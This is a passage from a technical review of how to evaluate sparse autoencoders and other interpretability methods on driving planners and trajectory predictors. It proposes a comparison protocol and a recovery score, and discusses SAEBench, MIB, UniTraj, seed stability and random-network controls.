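Gagvani and colleagues trained SAEs only on their own planner, although they had three planners well suited to comparing architectures. They had retrained two other scoring planners, GTRS-Dense and DrivoR, on the same 250,000 scenes as their own. The average errors were similar, at 1.48 m and 1.49 m compared with 1.40 m for their own planner.

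### How a model's outputs limit its explanations

GTRS has a separate scoring head for each driving rule, while iPad concentrates on one overall score. Motzkus and Bernhard argue that separate heads make a planner easier to interpret. For example, if a unit in GTRS raised the collision score by 0.3 and lowered the progress score by 0.3, ablating it would reveal both effects. If another planner predicted only the average of the two scores, the effects would cancel and the unit would seem irrelevant.

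Motzkus and Bernhard also define a measure of how specialised a unit is, based on the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

$$g_i = 1 - \frac{2}{H-1} \sum_{k=1}^{H-1} C_k(i)$$

Here $H$ is the number of heads, and $C_k(i)$ is the share of unit $i$'s total influence that falls on the $k$ heads it influences least. If a unit's influence on three heads is 0, 0.2 and 0.8, then $C_1 = 0$, $C_2 = 0.2$ and $g_i = 0.8$. A unit that influences all heads equally has $g_i = 0$, and one that influences a single head has $g_i = 1$. With only one head, the formula divides by zero, so this measure can't compare GTRS with a planner that has a single score.

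GTRS has more outputs than iPad that an experimenter can test separately, but it doesn't necessarily compute its decisions in a simpler way. iPad also has auxiliary outputs for mapping and collision prediction, which they could test in the same way.

Separate heads bring a problem of their own. Many of GTRS's heads reward the absence of a violation, and Motzkus and Bernhard note that the traffic-light head gives its maximum score when a scene contains no traffic light at all. Suppose this head computes

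$$\text{score} = 1 - 0.9\,z$$

where $z$ is the value of a "red light" unit. On an empty road, $z$ is 0 and the score is 1. For a candidate that runs a red light, $z$ is 1 and the score is 0.1. Someone who looks at the scenes with the highest scores will see mostly roads without traffic lights and learn nothing about what the head detects. Attribution methods that divide the score among the active units have the same difficulty, because they give the "red light" unit no credit on the empty road, even though the score is high because the unit is inactive.

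Motzkus and Bernhard recommend looking at the lowest scores for such heads. For future planners, they suggest predicting the violation itself, here $0.9\,z$, and then subtracting it from 1. Both designs would produce the same driving, but methods that search for high activations would find the unit more easily in the second. If a comparison favoured the second planner, the reason might be its output format rather than clearer concepts.

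Predictors such as Wayformer have no heads for driving rules, but an experimenter can compute comparable outputs from their predicted paths, such as the final heading, the distance travelled or whether a path enters a crosswalk. The same outputs can be computed from a planner's paths, which avoids most of the problems with heads.

### A protocol for comparing models and methods

A fair comparison needs to control the differences listed in the table:

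1. **Scenes and vehicle.** Run all models on the same recordings and have the predictor forecast the vehicle that made the recording, since this is the one the planner steers. Cut all paths to the shortest prediction horizon. The planner may receive a route instruction that the predictor lacks, so report left turns, right turns and straight driving separately.
2. **Concept list.** Write one list of concepts with rules that a program can apply to the recorded scene. Include only concepts that every model's inputs can reveal. A camera-based planner can see brake lights, for example, but Wayformer can't.
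3. **Sparsity.** Train each method at several sparsity levels and compare whole curves. Karvonen and colleagues recommend this because many metrics depend strongly on the number of active units.
4. **Layers.** Test several layers in each model and choose the best one on separate logs.
5. **Random seeds.** Train several copies of each model and several SAEs on each copy.
6. **Effects.** Measure changes in the predicted or selected path, in metres or degrees, instead of changes in the model's own scores.
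7. **Untrained network.** Repeat the tests of concept names on a copy of each model with random weights, as with probes.

The experimenter compares methods on one model at a time, and compares models using one method at a time. If the SAE is better on one model and the probes are better on another, neither method is better in general.

Without repeated seeds, the winner of a comparison between similar methods may be due to chance. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four similar versions of a Matryoshka SAE from three random seeds each and evaluated them with the metrics in *SAEBench*. On several metrics, a different version won with each seed. Only seven of the 34 metrics clearly separated the versions, and four of those seven measure reconstruction. Gagvani and colleagues used a single seed for their SAEs. Motzkus and Bernhard give one result for each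 of their twelve SAEs, so a small gap between two of them, such as 0.497 and 0.510 in driving score, could be due to the seed.

Chanin also gives a rule for noise in the evaluation itself. If five evaluations of the same SAE have a standard deviation of $s$, two single results have to differ by at least

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\,\sqrt{2}\,s \approx 3.93\,s$$

to be distinguishable with 95% confidence. If $s$ is 0.02, results of 0.80 and 0.86 are too close, because the required difference is 0.08. Differences between SAEs trained from different seeds come on top of this.

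### A normalised recovery score

Measuring everything in metres still doesn't make two models comparable. An SAE can seem harmless because it reconstructs the activations well, or because the later layers barely use them. To separate these cases, the experimenter can divide the damage done by the SAE by the damage done by removing the layer's information altogether:

$$R = 1 - \frac{D(\text{reconstruction})}{D(\text{mean ablation})}$$

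$D$ is the average distance between the original and new predictions, for example between their top-1 trajectories. Mean ablation replaces the activations in every scene with their average over many scenes. The recovery score $R$ is 1 if the SAE leaves every prediction unchanged, 0 if it changes predictions as much as mean ablation does, and negative if it changes them more.

The following figures for two invented models also include two other ways of removing the information:

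| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Shift caused by the reconstruction | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Shift caused by mean ablation | 1.00 m | 8.00 m |
| **Recovery with mean ablation** | **0.80** | **0.95** |
| Shift caused by activations from another scene | 1.60 m | 10.00 m |
| **Recovery with another scene** | **0.88** | **0.96** |
| Shift caused by zeros | 10.00 m | 8.00 m |
| **Recovery with zeros** | **0.98** | **0.95** |

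Model B's SAE preserves a larger share of its layer's influence on predictions than model A's does, although it shifts predictions twice as far in metres. Removing all the scene-specific information from A's layer shifts its predictions by only 1 m, perhaps because the past motion also reaches the decoder by another path. A's SAE preserves 80% of this influence. In model B, nearly all the information passes through the layer, and the SAE preserves 95% of its effect.

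Zero ablation reverses the ranking again. Suppose the activations in model A have a large component that is the same in every scene. Setting the activations to zero removes this component, so later layers receive inputs far outside their normal range. The resulting shift of 10 m makes almost any reconstruction look good. In model B, the activations average about zero, so both ablations have the same effect. Experimenters should therefore name their baseline in advance and report results for at least one other. If the ranking changes, they need to justify choosing one baseline over the other. Here, the argument for the mean is that it is closer to the activations in real scenes.

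The architecture also affects the baseline. In GTRS, mean ablation just before scoring gives every candidate the same vector and therefore the same score. The experimenter should then average $D$ over all candidates, because otherwise the result will depend on how the software breaks ties.

The Purdue planner starts every candidate from the vehicle's actual position, speed and heading and adds predicted accelerations and turns, so a fast car initially keeps its speed even after mean ablation. In Wayformer, speed information must pass through the scene embedding, so mean ablation gives fast and slow cars the same average path. Most of the damage may then come from the lost speed. If mean ablation shifts the predictions by 15 m, an SAE that preserves speed but loses lanes, lights and neighbours might shift them by 2 m and still get a recovery score of 0.87. A stricter baseline is the average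 over scenes with a similar speed. If this shifts the predictions by 2.5 m, the same SAE scores only 0.20.

The ratio should use averages over all scenes, rather than being calculated for each scene and then averaged. For a parked car, both the reconstruction and the ablation may shift the path by 1 cm, which would give that scene a recovery of zero even though nothing important has changed. The experimenter should also report $D(\text{mean ablation})$, because readers learn little about the model from a layer with little influence, even if $R$ is 1.

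No published driving study gives the numbers needed to calculate this score. Motzkus and colleagues measured Wayformer's usual error of 1.35 m against the car's recorded path, so it does not measure how much the scene embedding influences the prediction. Comparing Wayformer's shift of 0.263 m with that error therefore does not give a valid recovery score (1 − 0.263/1.35 = 0.81).

### What *SAEBench* and MIB offer

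*SAEBench* contains eight evaluations, and Karvonen and colleagues ran them on more than 200 SAEs. One is a score similar to $R$, called loss recovered:

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

$H$ is the language model's average error in predicting the next word: $H_{\text{orig}}$ for the original model, $H^*$ with the SAE and $H_0$ with the activations set to zero. Because $H$ measures accuracy, an SAE that improves the predictions has a loss recovered above 1. $R$ counts every change as damage, which is better suited to explaining the original model. Loss recovered is also risky for comparing models because it relies on setting activations to zero, for the same reason as with model A.

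Sparse probing is probably the most useful evaluation for driving. For each labelled property, it selects the $k$ units whose average values differ most between scenes with and without the property, then trains a linear probe on those units alone. With $k = 1$, it tests whether a single unit represents a property such as "car ahead". A probe trained on $k$ raw activations is a simple baseline.

Chanin found that this approach was most reliable with carefully chosen probe settings and 113 datasets, compared with five in the original version. A driving benchmark that tests velocity, acceleration and route instruction would have only three properties, so its results might depend heavily on which ones it includes.

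Two of the other evaluations, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, failed. Both ablate selected units and measure the effect on probes. With 500 units ablated, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which wrongly suggests that untrained SAEs are better. Anyone who adapts a metric from language models should therefore check that it improves during training and that it identifies good SAEs on artificial data with known directions.

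Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compare a wider range of methods, again on language models. One track covers circuits. Its faithfulness score for a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ is

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers one answer to another, and $\varnothing$ is the network with all its components ablated. Mueller and colleagues compute $f$ for circuits of many sizes and summarise the results in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average of $f$, and the circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average of $|1 - f|$.

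Suppose one method's circuits have $f = 0.4$ over half the range of sizes and 1.2 over the other half, while another method's circuits always have 0.8. Both methods have a CPR of 0.8, but their CMDs are 0.4 and 0.2. The second method is closer to the model because an $f$ of 1.2 means the circuit exaggerates the model's behaviour. CMD is the better choice for explaining a planner because, with CPR, an SAE that raises GTRS's driving score above the original would score higher for changing the planner.

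MIB's other track tests concepts by activation patching, which replaces activations with values from a counterfactual, an altered version of the input with a known difference. Distributed alignment search, a supervised method, did best, and SAE units did no better than raw activations.

That ranking may not last. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition based on MIB, methods that used non-linear functions brought substantial improvements on this track.

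Counterfactuals should be easier to produce for trajectory predictors than for text, since a program can delete the car ahead or turn a light from green to red in the input data. The outputs are harder to compare, because MIB compares two possible answers, whereas a predictor gives several paths that can each change in shape, length or probability. For "car ahead", $m$ could be the average distance travelled, and for "turning lane" the average final heading. MIB's private test set would also be worth copying, because many driving scenes come from a few public datasets.

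### Common data for trajectory predictors

UniTraj, which Feng, Bahari and colleagues presented in 2024, lets experimenters compare trajectory prediction architectures on the same data, which language benchmarks can't do. It converts several motion datasets, including nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo's, into a common format and trains predictors such as Wayformer and MTR on them. The models were noticeably less accurate on a dataset they had not trained on, so an experimenter should also check whether a concept keeps its meaning on a new dataset.

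UniTraj evaluates models' predictions but not explanations of them. To compare interpretability methods with it, an experimenter would have to add a list of concepts, a common place to read activations, interventions, and support for planners with camera input. nuScenes might make it possible to compare these planners with trajectory prediction models because it contains both camera images and the motion of other road users.

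### Whether the same units appear again

If a "car ahead" unit disappears when someone retrains the SAE, an engineer can't rely on it in the next version of the software. To compare two SAEs trained on the same activations, the experimenter can match their units by the directions in their decoders. Different models have activations of different lengths, so there the match has to use the units' values on the same scenes:

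$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{n} \max_{\text{matchings}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| r\big(z_i^A,\, z_{\text{match}(i)}^B\big) \right|$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between a unit in model A and its partner in model B, and each unit may have only one partner. Suppose A's two units correlate with B's first unit at 0.9 and 0.8, and with B's second unit at 0.2 and 0.3. If both could be paired with B's first unit, stability would be 0.85, even though B has no separate unit similar to A's second. With one partner each, it is 0.60. GTRS has unit values for every candidate, so the experimenter could use those of the selected candidate.

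Results from language models give reason to check whether an SAE's units depend on the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 units on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and found that the SAEs shared about 30% of their units. TopK SAEs, the type used in all three driving studies, depended more on the seed than SAEs that rely on a penalty for large values. The driving SAEs are smaller, so they may be more stable across seeds, but nobody has reported testing this.

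Lan, Torr and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs from different language models and found significant similarities. The two results are compatible, because two dictionaries can cover similar information while dividing it into different units. When comparing architectures, it would therefore help to report both the one-to-one match and how well all of B's units together predict each unit in A.

High stability across driving models could still have a trivial cause. Wayformer, GTRS and the Purdue planner all receive information about the vehicle's speed, so a "fast driving" unit may appear in each because of the input. Large dictionaries also produce some good matches by chance. Measuring stability again with each scene in one model paired with a random scene from a different log in the other model shows how high it would be without any real agreement.

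### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that shared inputs can produce convincing concepts even without a trained model. They trained SAEs on language models with random weights, and the units scored about as high on an automated interpretability test as those from trained models. A random network tests whether the units depend on anything the model has learned, whereas the randomised SAEs of Chanin and of Korznikov and colleagues test whether training the SAE matters.

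Trajectory predictors may be even more prone to this problem because, as with probes, many of the concepts are close to the inputs. An SAE on an untrained Wayformer could easily find units for fast cars or crowded scenes, and the scenes that activate those units most would look as convincing as those from a trained model.

The recovery score is less useful for this control because a random network's predictions are meaningless. Preserving them shows only that the SAE can compress activations.

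For planners, the experimenter also has to decide which weights to randomise. The Purdue planner uses an image network that was pretrained by other researchers and stayed frozen while the planner learned to drive. Randomising only the planner's own layers leaves the image network unchanged. If a "red light" unit still appears, it probably comes from the image network and not from learning to drive. Randomising both would then show whether the unit appears without the image network's training.
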